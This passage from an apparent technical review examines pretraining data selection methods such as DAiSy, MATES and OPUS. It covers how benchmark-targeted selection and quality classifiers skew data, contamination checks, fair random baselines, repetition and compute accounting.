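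On LAMBADA, however, which was not a target, mild selection raised the score at both model sizes and the strictest selection lowered it, by about 5 points for the larger model. Each run used a single seed, so the 2-point rise for the smaller model could be partly chance.

These runs also show that an accurate speed-up figure for one kind of text can be misleading about another. With a window of 4, the selected models reached the baseline's final loss on benchmark text with 7.6 times fewer tokens at 124 million parameters and 4.7 times fewer at 720 million. On general web text, the same models still had a loss 0.11 to 0.12 nats higher than the baseline's when training ended.

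The gains and losses came with a change in the mix of training documents. At 124 million parameters, science and academic pages made up 16 percent of the documents with a window of 4, 30 percent with a window of 16 and 37 percent with a window of 64. The share of food and marketing pages also grew. The increase in food pages may reflect PIQA's questions about household tasks, though nobody tested this.

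At mild selectivity, the choice of target affected benchmark loss much more than the choice of scorer. Fan and Jaggi compared DAiSy with a simple method that ranks documents by how similar their embeddings are to the average embedding of the target text. At 124 million parameters, with the benchmark target and a window of 4, benchmark loss was 3.321 for the simple method and 3.299 for DAiSy. With the pool-like target, DAiSy reached only 3.550. Changing the target therefore made a difference of 0.25 nats, compared with about 0.02 for changing the scorer. The gap between the scorers did grow as selection became stricter.

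A balanced target does not guarantee balanced training data. In a multilingual experiment, a 124-million-parameter model trained on web pages in French, German, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian. The natural mix was about half Chinese, but the target contained benchmark questions in all six languages. With a window of 16, about 80 percent of the tokens DAiSy selected were Chinese.

The benchmark loss fell for the first 5 billion tokens and then rose again, ending almost level with the baseline. Loss on Chinese text kept improving while loss on the other five languages got much worse, and most of this was not visible in the average.

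Nothing in the utility formula prevents such a drift. It adds up the benefit over the whole target, so a document that greatly helps with Chinese questions can outscore one that helps a little with all six languages. The direction of the drift also depended on the scorer. With the same target, only 17.6 percent of the tokens chosen by embedding similarity were Chinese. When Fan and Jaggi balanced the languages in the candidate stream and added well-rated web pages to the target, DAiSy's share of Chinese rose only from 15.4 to 31.5 percent. The benchmark loss was 3.185, against 3.443 for a random baseline on the same balanced stream. General web loss still rose by about 0.25 nats.

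### A "high-quality" set as the target

A curated set isn't tied to a particular test, but using one as the target can still make general web loss worse. This happened again when Fan and Jaggi also tried web pages rated as highly educational, although benchmark scores rose. Nait Saada and colleagues at Apple did the most detailed study of such targets. They examined quality classifiers, which raise the same question of what a model learns from a trusted set.

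The classifier trains on equal numbers of trusted and pool documents. If it separates them as well as possible, its score $s(x)$ depends only on a ratio $r(x)$:

$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{HQ}}(x)}{p_{\text{pool}}(x)}, \qquad s(x) = \frac{r(x)}{1 + r(x)}$$

Here $p_{\text{HQ}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{pool}}(x)$ are the probabilities of drawing document $x$ from the trusted set and from the pool. Documents with a higher likelihood ratio, $p_{\text{HQ}}(x)/p_{\text{pool}}(x)$, rank higher. A document therefore scores highly if it is much more probable under the trusted set than under the pool, even if it is not typical of the trusted set.

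Suppose news articles make up 20 percent of the trusted set and 10 percent of the pool, while worked exam questions make up 1 percent of the trusted set and 0.01 percent of the pool. The ratio is 2 for news and 100 for exam questions, so news scores 0.67 and exam questions score 0.99. A strict filter keeps the exam questions and drops the news, even though the trusted set contains twenty times as much news as exam questions.

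Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on 8 billion tokens of filtered web text, varying the trusted set and the fraction of the pool they kept. As they kept less of the pool, accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose, apart from a dip at the strictest setting when the trusted set was mathematical web pages. But loss on the trusted set itself fell at first and then rose for every set except ARC-Easy. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the trusted text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered pool.

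The explanation is that the filter also filters the trusted set. If it keeps documents whose ratio is at least $\tau$, the distribution of the kept text is

$$p_{\text{kept}}(x) \propto \mathbf{1}[r(x) \ge \tau]\; p_{\text{pool}}(x) = \mathbf{1}[r(x) \ge \tau]\; \frac{p_{\text{HQ}}(x)}{r(x)}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Any part of the trusted set that looks like ordinary web text has a low ratio and disappears. In the example above, a threshold of 5 would remove all the news, and a model trained on the result would be badly prepared for a fifth of the trusted set.

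To check this, Nait Saada and colleagues divided KnowledgePile into ten equal parts by classifier score. As filtering became stricter, loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring part and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring one. Averaging the loss over all ten parts gave the U-shaped curve. The highest-scoring part was also closest to ARC-Easy in embedding space. Fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on that part alone improved its ARC-Easy score, but fine-tuning on the same number of tokens from the whole of KnowledgePile did not.

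They also tried importance sampling, which selects web documents so that their overall distribution matches the trusted set. With OpenOrca as the trusted set, importance sampling gave a lower loss on OpenOrca than the classifier did, but worse benchmark results. With ARC-Easy as the trusted set, it did better on both measures. Matching the trusted set closely therefore helps when that set is also the test, but otherwise the classifier's distortion can happen to move the data closer to the test.

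A further experiment is less convincing. A model trained on the best 20 percent of the pool, as ranked by a classifier based on OpenOrca, scored 50.1 percent. The researchers then used that 20 percent as a new trusted set, filtered again down to the top 1 percent, and got 53.8 percent. They conclude that filtering can beat training on the high-quality data directly, but the second filter was far stricter, and stricter filtering alone usually raised scores in their other experiments.

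Nait Saada and colleagues then asked whether the classifier measures quality in any general sense. They propose a property called data-conditioning. A clean dataset is better conditioned than a messy one if a model trained on the clean data has a lower loss on the messy data than a model trained on the messy data itself. This could not happen with perfect training, as the previous section explained, so if it does happen, the clean data must make learning easier, which is close to what a general speed-up requires.

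When the researchers ran the test on text with shuffled tokens in some documents, models trained on collections with less shuffling usually did better even on collections with more. The classifier's scores failed the test, because training on higher-scoring documents did not generally make models better at predicting lower-scoring ones. Some bands of middling documents also prepared models for the top 5 percent better than the top 5 percent did. The benchmark gains from this filter therefore look more like a shift towards the benchmarks than faster learning of everything. Most of this evidence comes from small models, and the researchers checked only the shuffling result across model sizes, from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

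Classifiers can also pick up features that have little to do with content. OpenOrca documents are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier trained on them gave higher scores to short pages. Removing the shortest OpenOrca documents didn't remove this preference. It went away only when the researchers matched the lengths of the pool documents used to train the classifier.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) found in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* that writing style also affects how classifiers rate a document's educational value. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia while keeping their information. They then scored both versions with three widely used classifiers, which rate educational value from 0 to 5. Rewriting raised the average score from 1.19 to 1.49 for one classifier and from 1.2 to about 1.6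 for the other two. Between 5 and 7 percent of the documents crossed the usual threshold of 3 only after rewriting. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas.

Some of the rise may be deserved, because a rewrite can remove clutter and make a page clearer. The experiment doesn't separate clarity from style. But if a score favours encyclopaedic phrasing, it favours some continuations over others in almost every sentence. The calculation in the previous section showed that more training on the same weighted data doesn't remove that kind of preference.

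### When the target resembles the test

If selecting data to target a benchmark raises the model's score, the model may have learned more about the subject, had more practice with the type of question, or seen some of the test questions. The score alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* comes closest to separating them, by comparing targets that are in the final evaluation with targets that aren't. Its method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), keeps the web documents most similar to benchmark questions. Two models with 7 billion parameters were each trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, one with ten standard benchmarks as the target and the other with 39 different benchmarks. DCLM-Baseline in the table is a popular quality classifier applied to the same pool.

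| Selection method | Average on the 10 benchmarks (%) | Average on the 39 benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR, targeting the 10 | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR, targeting the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |

The model trained on unfiltered data scored 63.3 percent on the ten benchmarks. Selecting data to target those ten raised the score by 3.2 points, and targeting the other 39 raised it by 1.7, so about half of the gain didn't depend on aiming at the tested benchmarks. But the model that targeted the ten did worse on the 39 than both the unfiltered model and the model that targeted the 39.

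Narrower targets had stronger effects. In shorter runs of 140 billion tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on data selected for HellaSwag alone scored 61.5 percent on HellaSwag and 28.7 percent on MMLU. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge on which guessing scores 25 percent. Targeting all ten benchmarks gave 59.9 percent on HellaSwag and 48.9 percent on MMLU.

The same study tried other kinds of text as targets, and prestigious sources didn't help. Average scores on the ten benchmarks were 56.0 percent without filtering, 55.9 with Wikipedia as the target and 52.6 with scientific papers from arXiv. A set of short mathematics questions and answers gave 60.4. The question-and-answer format can't be the whole explanation for that gain, because StackExchange, a large question-and-answer site, gave only 56.3.

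*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) shows how large the effect of practice can be. The researchers compared 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal training compute, models trained after November 2023 led older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 problems for GSM8K. The lead shrank to about half a point on each test, too small to be statistically significant.

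The newer models' lead depended on the format of the questions. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag are usually scored by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the text of each possible answer, and newer models had almost no advantage under this procedure. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the answers as options and asked the model to pick one, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC-Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. The questions were the same in both formats, so memorised test items are an unlikely explanation. Most of the difference came from skill at multiple-choice questions.

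These models differed in many ways besides data selection, but the same problem can arise whenever developers use benchmarks to choose training data. Answering multiple-choice questions is a real skill, so practising it does change what a model learns. But brief fine-tuning can also teach this skill, so having it is weak evidence of a deeper change in what the model knows.

### Checks to run

The evaluation should include whole families of tasks unlike the target. Leaving out individual benchmarks isn't enough, because scores on related benchmarks improve together. In the BETR experiments, a model that targeted SciQ scored 51.2 percent on ARC-Challenge, almost the same as the 51.4 percent from targeting ARC-Challenge itself. Fan and Jaggi count OpenBookQA as an untargeted task, but it asks elementary science questions, much like three of their five targets. With a window of 64, the OpenBookQA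 score of their 124-million-parameter model rose from 17.0 to 23.6 percent, while its LAMBADA score fell.

Next, researchers can ask the same questions in several formats. A gain in knowledge should show up whether the model picks an option, completes a sentence or writes an answer. But a model may learn to handle some formats much later than others. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), a model could first retrieve facts by sentence completion at about 70,000 training steps, by ordinary multiple choice at 99,000, and by a negated form of multiple choice only at 868,000. If two models differ in one format at one checkpoint, it may therefore mean only that one of them learned that format sooner.

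Giving both models the same fine-tuning before the test also removes differences in how much practice they have had with that kind of test. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used this check on a model whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its training data. The filtered model scored lower on a biology test, perhaps because the filter had also removed multiple-choice questions. After both models had trained on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, the filtered one still scored significantly lower, so it did know less biology. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that the result for reasoning tasks can depend heavily on the choice of fine-tuning data. A comparison is more convincing if it holds with two or three different fine-tuning sets.

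Checks for leaked test questions should cover the selected data as well as the pool, because selection can concentrate leaks that were rare in the pool. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, describes an experiment in which several quality classifiers ranked web documents with benchmark questions hidden among them. The DCLM classifier put the questions near the top. If a filter keeps 5 percent of the documents and nearly all of the leaked questions, those questions become about $1/0.05 = 20$ times as common in training. The random baseline would have no such increase, so the comparison would be unfair even though both models used the same pool.

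The most thorough check is to remove the leaked documents and train again. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), researchers removed every document that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark, or 0.13 percent of a pool of 630 million. They then repeated the selection on the remaining documents and retrained a 1.34-billion-parameter model on 70 billion tokens. After this, the filter's advantage over a random control could not come from copied questions.

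Such a search misses paraphrases, so the BETR researchers did not attempt it on a pool that contained 1.9 trillion tokens of machine-rewritten text. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) combines exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and a comparison of meaning, but it had only 1,535 training tasks to check. For billions of web pages, a practical compromise would be to use embeddings to find the selected documents closest to each test question and compare only those in detail.

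Finally, researchers can test how much of the gain comes from the target by running the same scorer at the same selectivity with a neutral target, drawn at random from the pool. Fan and Jaggi's version gave 16 topics equal weight, so it was only approximately neutral, and a plain random sample would be cleaner. If the neutral run matches the main run, the gain came from something both runs share, such as dropping very short or garbled pages. If only the main run improves, the target is responsible, and the results on distant tasks show how much performance was lost there.

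## Building a fair random baseline

A training run on selected data usually differs in several ways from a baseline run on documents drawn uniformly from the pool. The selector may change the mix of subjects, favour short pages, keep more or fewer duplicates, repeat some documents many times, and use extra compute to choose documents. Any of these can change the results, so a researcher who credits the whole difference to the utility scores may be measuring something much simpler.

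### Domain mix and the case for strong baselines

Selecting documents by utility score often changes the mix of subjects. When DAiSy used benchmark questions as the target, for example, the share of science pages grew. If a model trained on such a selection does better on science questions, training on more randomly chosen science pages might have produced the same result. Researchers can check whether the mix changed by labeling the documents in the selected and random training sets by topic and source, then comparing each topic's share of the tokens. If the shares differ, the selected run needs a second baseline trained on random documents in the same topic proportions as the selected set.

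A uniform draw can also be a weak baseline. In *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*, Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025) compared nine ways of mixing the sources in Dolma, an open collection of 2.1 trillion tokens. They trained models with 550 million to 4.1 billion parameters and ranked the mixes on five tasks. UniMax, which requires only each source's token count, ranked first. It gives every source an equal share of training but caps how many times a source can repeat. If a source is too small to fill its share under that cap, the other sources make up the difference.

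UniMax had an average rank of 1.2 when text was plentiful and 2.0 when it was scarce, against 2.4 and 4.4 for the best mix learned by an algorithm. A uniform draw from the pool, which samples each source in proportion to its size, came seventh of the nine when text was plentiful. A selector that beats a uniform draw may therefore still lose to a rule that takes almost no compute. Held and colleagues then added utility estimates to UniMax. In a separate comparison of five mixes, their best version had an average rank of 1.6, against 2.0 for plain UniMax and 4.0 for the hand-made mix.

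Fan and Jaggi compared DAiSy with a stricter baseline of this kind. When DAiSy's target was highly educational web pages, they also trained a model on random pages from FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier had rated as educational. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks, in percent.

| Run | 124M parameters | 720M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random pages from FineWeb | 43.2 | 49.0 |
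| Random pages from FineWeb-Edu | 45.1 | 52.2 |
| DAiSy, window of 4 | 45.0 | 51.7 |
| DAiSy, window of 16 | 45.3 | 52.9 |
| DAiSy, window of 64 | 46.5 | 53.1 |

DAiSy with a window of 16 scored 2.1 points higher than random FineWeb pages at the smaller size and 3.9 points higher at the larger. It scored 0.3 and 0.7 points higher than the classifier, and with a window of 4 it scored slightly lower than the classifier. A ready-made filter could therefore provide most of the apparent benefit of learned utility. Each run used one seed, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

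A stricter baseline should complement the uniform one, not replace it, because changing the pool changes what the comparison tests. In one set of OPUS experiments, Wang and colleagues let OPUS select only from FineWeb-Edu's lower-rated pages, while the competing methods trained on the higher-rated ones. OPUS still matched or beat them. That result is impressive, but the size of the gap doesn't measure the value of the scores, because the methods drew from different text.

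### Document length and duplicates

Selectors can favour short documents for purely statistical reasons. DAiSy scores a document by the gradient of its average loss per token. If each token adds roughly independent noise, the noise in that average shrinks with the square root of the document's length, so the score of a 100-token document is about $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times as noisy as that of a 1,000-token document. Short documents are therefore overrepresented at both ends of the ranking, and a filter that keeps the top few percent will keep too many of them even if the scores are pure noise. DAiSy's predictor averages out some of this noise by learning from many documents at once. MATES labels documents one at a time, so it also needs its predictor to average out the noise.

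A shift towards short pages can improve results on benchmarks made of short questions and worsen them on long passages, whatever the pages are about. It also means that 10 percent of the documents may hold much less than 10 percent of the tokens. Researchers can detect the shift by plotting document lengths in both training sets. To correct for it, they can sort the pool into length bands and draw as many baseline tokens from each band as the selected set has in that band. They should also pack documents into training sequences the same way for both runs.

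Duplicates can distort the comparison in either direction. Near-copies get nearly equal scores, so a selector tends to keep all of them or none. If it keeps them, the model trains repeatedly on text that is recorded as different documents. If it drops them, the gain may come from removing duplicates, which can be done without utility scores. Yu and colleagues included a baseline that only removed documents with nearly the same meaning. With a 410-million-parameter model, average accuracy was 44.5 percent for random data, 45.2 with duplicates removed and 45.8 for MATES. If these figures are taken at face value, removing duplicates produced about half of the gain, but differences this small are close to the benchmarks' sampling error.

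The simplest control is to remove duplicates from the pool before sampling either training set. Some will remain, so the near-copies in each set are worth counting too.

### Unique tokens and repetition

A filter leaves less text to train on. If the pool holds $P$ tokens, the filter keeps a share $k$ of them and training uses $D$ tokens, then

$$\text{passes over the kept text} = \frac{D}{kP}, \qquad \text{passes for the random run} = \frac{D}{P}$$

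With $k = 0.1$, the selected run has gone through its data ten times by the time the random run has seen the pool once. Its model may then do worse because it has memorised its documents, even if they were well chosen. A researcher who looks only at the final loss could wrongly conclude that the scores were useless.

How much repetition hurts depends on how it is spread. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which about four passes over a whole corpus were nearly as good as fresh text. In their own experiments, 90 percent of the training tokens were fresh and the other 10 percent came from a small set of documents repeated many times. They kept compute fixed and varied only the size of that set, which determined the number of repeats.

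The damage peaked in the middle of the range. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst case came from repeating about 4.5 million tokens around 155 times. That model ended no better than one trained without repetition on 67 percent of the compute. Yet the average number of passes, total tokens divided by unique tokens, was only about 1.1. Because the average can be low even when some data is repeated often enough to do harm, researchers should report how many tokens the model saw once, twice, ten times and so on.

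Some kinds of text can usefully be repeated more often than others. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) fixed the training budget for each model size and used web pages for the part that the repeated text didn't fill. The best number of repeats was about five for mathematics and lower for code, Wikipedia and medical text. The best number hardly changed when Li and colleagues varied the amount of unique text fourfold, which suggests that the limit comes from overfitting rather than from the subject's larger share of training as repeats increase.

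Results from a small model may not carry over to a larger one. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, mixed a fixed corpus of 100 million tokens with general web text. On Proof-Pile-2, a collection of mathematical text, a 50-million-parameter model did better with 16 passes than with 8. At 520 million parameters, 8 passes beat 16 by about 0.5 nats in all twelve paired comparisons. More passes also mean longer training in this design, so compute isn't held fixed. This strengthens the result at 520 million parameters, because the 8-pass runs did better with half the tokens.

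Li and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models tolerating slightly more repetition. They gave larger models proportionally more unique text, whereas Wang and Kanamori kept the repeated corpus the same size. A small-scale test of repetition should therefore use the same ratio of tokens to parameters as the large run.

In DAiSy's limited-pool experiment, where the selector could return to the same documents, Fan and Jaggi cut FineWeb to 10 billion tokens and trained 124-million-parameter models on 33.6 billion tokens. Uniform training repeated each document 3.36 times and did about as well as training on the full pool. With a window of 16 and the benchmark target, DAiSy's candidate stream goes through the small pool about $16 \times 33.6 / 10 \approx 54$ times, so a document that always ranks near the top can enter training dozens of times.

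The outcome depended on the decay factor $\gamma$, which controls how quickly old labels lose influence on the selector. With $\gamma = 0.99$ or 0.999 (the default), the selector kept choosing from a narrow set of documents, mostly scientific ones, and the model had overfitted by the time it had trained on about 20 billion tokens. The selector then chose unused documents, and the model partly recovered. A model trained on documents chosen by a fixed ranking of embedding similarity also overfitted, and it never recovered because the ranking could not change. The best setting was $\gamma = 0.9$, at which a label loses most of its influence within about 40 training steps.

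| Run at 124M parameters | Benchmark loss | General web loss | Share of the small pool used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, full pool | 3.521 | 2.887 | – |
| DAiSy, full pool | 3.160 | 3.163 | – |
| DAiSy, 10B pool, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 3.325 | 3.081 | 42.6% |
| The same, with a penalty on repeats | 3.352 | 2.934 | 78.5% |

Even at its best setting, DAiSy's advantage on benchmark text fell from 0.36 to about 0.20 nats. It used 42.6 percent of the pool, making roughly eight passes over those documents. Fan and Jaggi also tried lowering a document's score each time the model trained on it. They judged this penalty unhelpful because it raised loss on benchmark text, but the increase was only 0.03 nats, while loss on general web text fell by 0.15 nats. A developer who cares about both might well prefer to use the penalty. A different penalty, on documents whose gradients pointed the same way as recent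 updates, improved both losses.

There are two ways to keep repetition from biasing the comparison. One is to start with a pool of at least $D/k$ tokens, so that the selected run never repeats text. Yu and colleagues did this for MATES by selecting a fifth of a pool five times as large as each training stage needed. The other is to train the baseline on a random subset of $kP$ tokens for as many passes as the selected run makes over its own text.

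The second method also needs a run on the whole pool, because a developer with limited text could always choose not to filter. The gap between the two random runs measures the loss from having less unique text, and the selector is worth using only if it improves results by more than that. The loss can grow with training length. To test this without a long run, Held and colleagues shrink the pool. For a run of 100 billion tokens to imitate one of 1.6 trillion, they keep a random sixteenth of each source, so that the short run repeats its text as often as the long one would.

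### Four control arms

Four control runs, or arms, can separate most of these effects. Each uses the same model, training settings, cleaned pool and number of training tokens as the selected run.

| Arm | What it has in common with the selected run | What the selected run's lead measures |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | Pool and number of tokens | The whole selection procedure |
| Permuted scores | Also the weights, repeats and batch-building steps | Which documents get the high scores |
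| Matched random | Domain mix, document lengths and repeats | The choice among similar documents |
| Reshuffled selection | The documents themselves, with their repeats | The order of training |

The uniform arm answers the practical question of whether to use the selector at all, but it can't explain the answer.

For the permuted arm, researchers run the full selection pipeline and then shuffle the scores among the documents, which removes only the link between a document and its score. This control matters most for reweighting, where the extra gradient noise from uneven weights may alone make the model worse. If the permuted arm does worse than the uniform arm, whatever hurt it also affects the selected run. If it does better, something other than the scores is helping, such as a change in how the program builds batches.

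When scores change during training, the shuffle should give each document a fixed partner of similar length and use that partner's score throughout. Reshuffling the scores at every step in DAiSy's limited-pool experiment would spread training evenly over all the documents, whereas the real selector used fewer than half of them. The scores should also come from a log of the selected run. DAiSy learns from the documents it picks, so a live selector with shuffled scores would soon learn different preferences and repeat documents in a different pattern.

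The matched arm uses random documents, but in the proportions the selector chose. The researcher divides the pool into cells by domain and length, counts the tokens the selected run took from each cell, and draws the same number at random from the same cell. If $L_U$, $L_M$ and $L_S$ are the final losses of the uniform, matched and selected runs on some kind of text, then

$$L_U - L_S = (L_U - L_M) + (L_M - L_S)$$

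The first bracket is the gain from changing the domain mix and document lengths, and the second is the gain from choosing well within each cell. If the second is close to zero, the developer can replace the utility scores with a few dozen domain weights.

The random draw has to sample from all the documents in a cell, including those the selector picked. Otherwise the baseline would consist only of documents the selector rejected. If the selector took half of a cell and its picks really were better, their measured advantage over the rejects would be twice their advantage over the cell's average.

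The width of the cells is a judgement call. "Science" is probably too broad, since a selector may favour school science over research papers. With thousands of narrow topics, the matching would reproduce much of the score-based selection, and the second bracket would shrink for that reason alone. Running the arm with both broad and narrow cells would show how much the answer depends on cell width.

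The reshuffled arm trains on the same documents as the selected run, with the same repeats and weights, but in random order. It tests the claim behind OPUS, DAiSy and MATES that the right document depends on the model's current state. Yu and colleagues tested this claim differently, by fitting MATES's predictor once, at a single checkpoint, and using it for the whole run. Accuracy dropped noticeably. But fixing the predictor changes which documents are picked as well as their order, so the drop can't be attributed to timing alone.

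If the reshuffled arm does as well as the selected run, the order didn't matter. The developer could then save the list of documents and train other models on it without running the selector again. For a method whose ratings never change, such as DataRater, the order is already random. The reshuffled arm then just repeats the selected run, but comparing the two still measures how much results vary by chance.

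### Counting the compute

Scoring takes compute that the random run could have used to train for longer. Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning about this in *No Train No Gain*, which tested two methods that run a large batch through the model and train on only part of it. Selective backprop favours examples with a high loss, and RHO loss favours those where the model's loss most exceeds that of a small model trained on held-out data.

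After 24 hours of training, the plain baseline had a validation loss of 2.10, against 2.16 for RHO loss and 2.18 for selective backprop. In a second test that didn't count the time spent selecting examples, RHO loss was slightly ahead of the baseline, at 2.19 against 2.21, while selective backprop still trailed at 2.23. So RHO loss picked somewhat better examples, but the improvement was too small to make up for the time spent finding them.

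Two runs can be matched on training tokens, floating-point operations or GPU-hours, and each suits a different question. Matching tokens shows which data the model learns more from per token, so it is the right basis for studying what the model learns. Floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications, include the work of scoring and don't depend on the hardware. GPU-hours also include time spent loading data or waiting. The last two measures can differ a good deal. With a window of 4 at 124 million parameters, DAiSy adds 5.6 percent to the operations but 17 percent to the time, partly because the program reads embeddings for four times as many documents. At 720 million parameters, it adds only 6 percent to the time.

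The label "compute-matched" therefore needs checking. Wang and colleagues use it for OPUS runs that train on the same number of tokens as the baseline, 30 billion, and they report the scoring as extra overhead. By the definitions above, that is a comparison at equal tokens.

Fan and Jaggi measured all three selectors on the same hardware, with 124-million-parameter models and 33.6 billion training tokens. Because they developed DAiSy, the table also gives the results each method's own developers report. The accuracy gains come from different models and benchmarks, so they can't be compared with one another.

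| Method | GPU-hours measured by Fan and Jaggi | Extra operations reported by the method's developers | Average gain over random data reported by the method's developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 28.8 | – | – |
| DAiSy | 32.6 to 43.4 | 5.6% | 1.9 points at 124M and 3.4 at 720M (window of 4) |
| MATES | 76.8 | 28% at 410M, 13% at 1B | 1.3 points at 410M, 1.1 at 1B |
| OPUS | about 209 | 4.7% | 2.2 points |

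In Fan and Jaggi's runs, MATES beat the random baseline at equal tokens, with a benchmark loss of 3.435 against 3.521, but did worse at equal GPU-hours. When the random run finished, after 28.8 GPU-hours, MATES had reached only 3.573 and OPUS 3.625. OPUS had by then trained for about 39,000 of the planned 256,000 steps. Fan and Jaggi stopped the OPUS run early and estimated its total GPU-hours from the time per step. A version of OPUS that selects fixed-length chunks instead of documents would have taken about 125 GPU-hours. MATES took 66.5 GPU-hours when selection began later, at step 32,000.

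The gap between these costs and the developers' own figures has a partly innocent explanation: a very small model is the worst case for an expensive scorer. Scoring needs only a forward pass, which takes about a third of the operations per parameter that training does. If the scorer has $N_s$ parameters, the main model has $N$, and the scorer reads $m$ candidate tokens for each one kept, then

$$\frac{\text{scoring compute}}{\text{training compute}} \approx \frac{2\,m\,N_s}{6\,N}$$

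MATES scores documents with BERT-base, which has about 85 million non-embedding parameters, and $m$ is 5. The formula gives about 1.1 for a 124-million-parameter model and 0.14 for a one-billion-parameter model. The measured figures are close, at 1.27 for the smaller model in Fan and Jaggi's run and 0.13 for the larger in Yu and colleagues' run, though they also include labelling documents and refitting BERT. Yu and colleagues say that MATES more than halves the total operations needed to reach a given accuracy. The 124-million-parameter result is consistent with this but shows that the saving depends on model size.

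Sequence length also matters for OPUS, which scores only the first 512 tokens of each candidate. That is at most a twelfth of a sequence in Wang and colleagues' runs, but a quarter in Fan and Jaggi's, which used 2,048-token sequences.

For the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the Muon optimiser, OPUS raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 40.3 to 41.8 percent, while a run on randomly selected data with twice as many tokens reached 41.3 percent. But most of the improvement came from one test of pronoun resolution, where the score rose from 36.5 to 48.1 percent. Without that test, the OPUS average is 0.3 points above the equal-token baseline and 0.6 points below the longer random run.

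DAiSy's compute accounting is also incomplete, because the four additions to training that it lists don't include computing the document embeddings. The encoder is about the size of BERT-base. If it reads every candidate in full, the formula implies that computing the embeddings would take about 0.9 times the training compute for a window of 4 and nearly 15 times for a window of 64. The first figure would cut DAiSy's saving on benchmark text at 124 million parameters from about sevenfold to about fourfold. Reading only the start of each document or reusing embeddings from earlier work would take less compute.

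How much of the scoring compute to count toward a model's total depends on whether other models will use the same scores. Embeddings depend only on the text, so one set can be reused for every later model trained on that pool. A fixed rating network such as DataRater's is also reusable, so a developer can divide the compute used to train it among all the models that use its ratings. OPUS's scores and MATES's measured utilities depend on the state of one model, so all the compute used to produce them should count toward that model's total.

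If scoring takes $C_s$ operations once and saves $\Delta$ operations for each model trained afterwards, the total saving equals the scoring compute after $C_s/\Delta$ models. If scoring takes as much compute as one training run and saves a fifth of each later run, this takes five models. The calculation should count only models that the developer will train on the same pool and for a similar target. It also assumes that the saving holds for all of them, which needs testing if the later models are larger. $C_s$ should include the compute used to try out windows, targets and temperatures.

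Yu and colleagues also plot their results against training steps alone, arguing that selection can run in parallel on extra hardware. This is reasonable if all that matters is how soon the model is ready, but the extra hardware still costs money, and the random run could have used it too.

Researchers can match compute by giving the random baseline more tokens. If selection adds 28 percent to the operations, the baseline trains on 28 percent more text, with a learning-rate schedule planned for the longer run from the start. They should also run the equal-token baseline to test what the model learned from the selected data, because the compute-matched baseline tests only whether selection is worth the extra compute.

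## Training settings and small proxy models

The control arms described above train with the same settings as the selected run, but the best settings depend on the data. If researchers tune the learning rate on randomly selected text and use it for both arms, the selected arm trains at a rate tuned for the random arm, and part of any difference between them may come from the learning rate.

### How a shared setting can decide the winner

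In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained GPT2-Small (125 million parameters) on two versions of DCLM, a widely used collection of filtered web pages. At one learning rate, the model trained on ordinary DCLM had lower validation loss and a higher average score on five benchmarks. At a slightly higher rate, the model trained on the other version did better on both measures. The researchers used three random seeds for each rate, and both rates were close to the best for this model, so someone could reasonably have picked either rate and, depending on the choice, reached opposite conclusions about which version was better.

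The second version, described as more strictly deduplicated, differs from ordinary DCLM only in its tighter limits on repetition within a page. Ordinary DCLM drops a page if repeated ten-word phrases make up more than 10 percent of its characters, and the stricter version lowers that limit to 3 percent.

Quality filtering also changes the best learning rate. Wang, Wu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on six mixes of higher-rated and lower-rated web text. Mixes with more higher-rated text needed higher learning rates. At a rate of 0.003, the mix with 70 percent higher-rated text ranked first. But when each mix was trained at its own best rate, the 70 percent mix was more than 0.05 nats worse than the 50 percent mix. Training at rates below 0.001 gave the correct ranking.

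Weight decay, a setting that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, matters when a filter leaves so little text that training has to repeat it. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, trained models with 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens. Ten passes over filtered text scored an average of 0.489 on 22 tasks with the usual weight decay and 0.523 with twice as much. With a single pass, doubling the weight decay lowered the score slightly, from 0.550 to 0.547. Ten passes over the filtered text beat one pass over the ten times larger collection it came from, but only with the adjusted weight decay, so a comparison with identical settings would have made the filter look harmful.

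The learning-rate schedule also interacts with repetition. Li, Gu and colleagues found that models tolerated fewer repeats when learning-rate decay began earlier.

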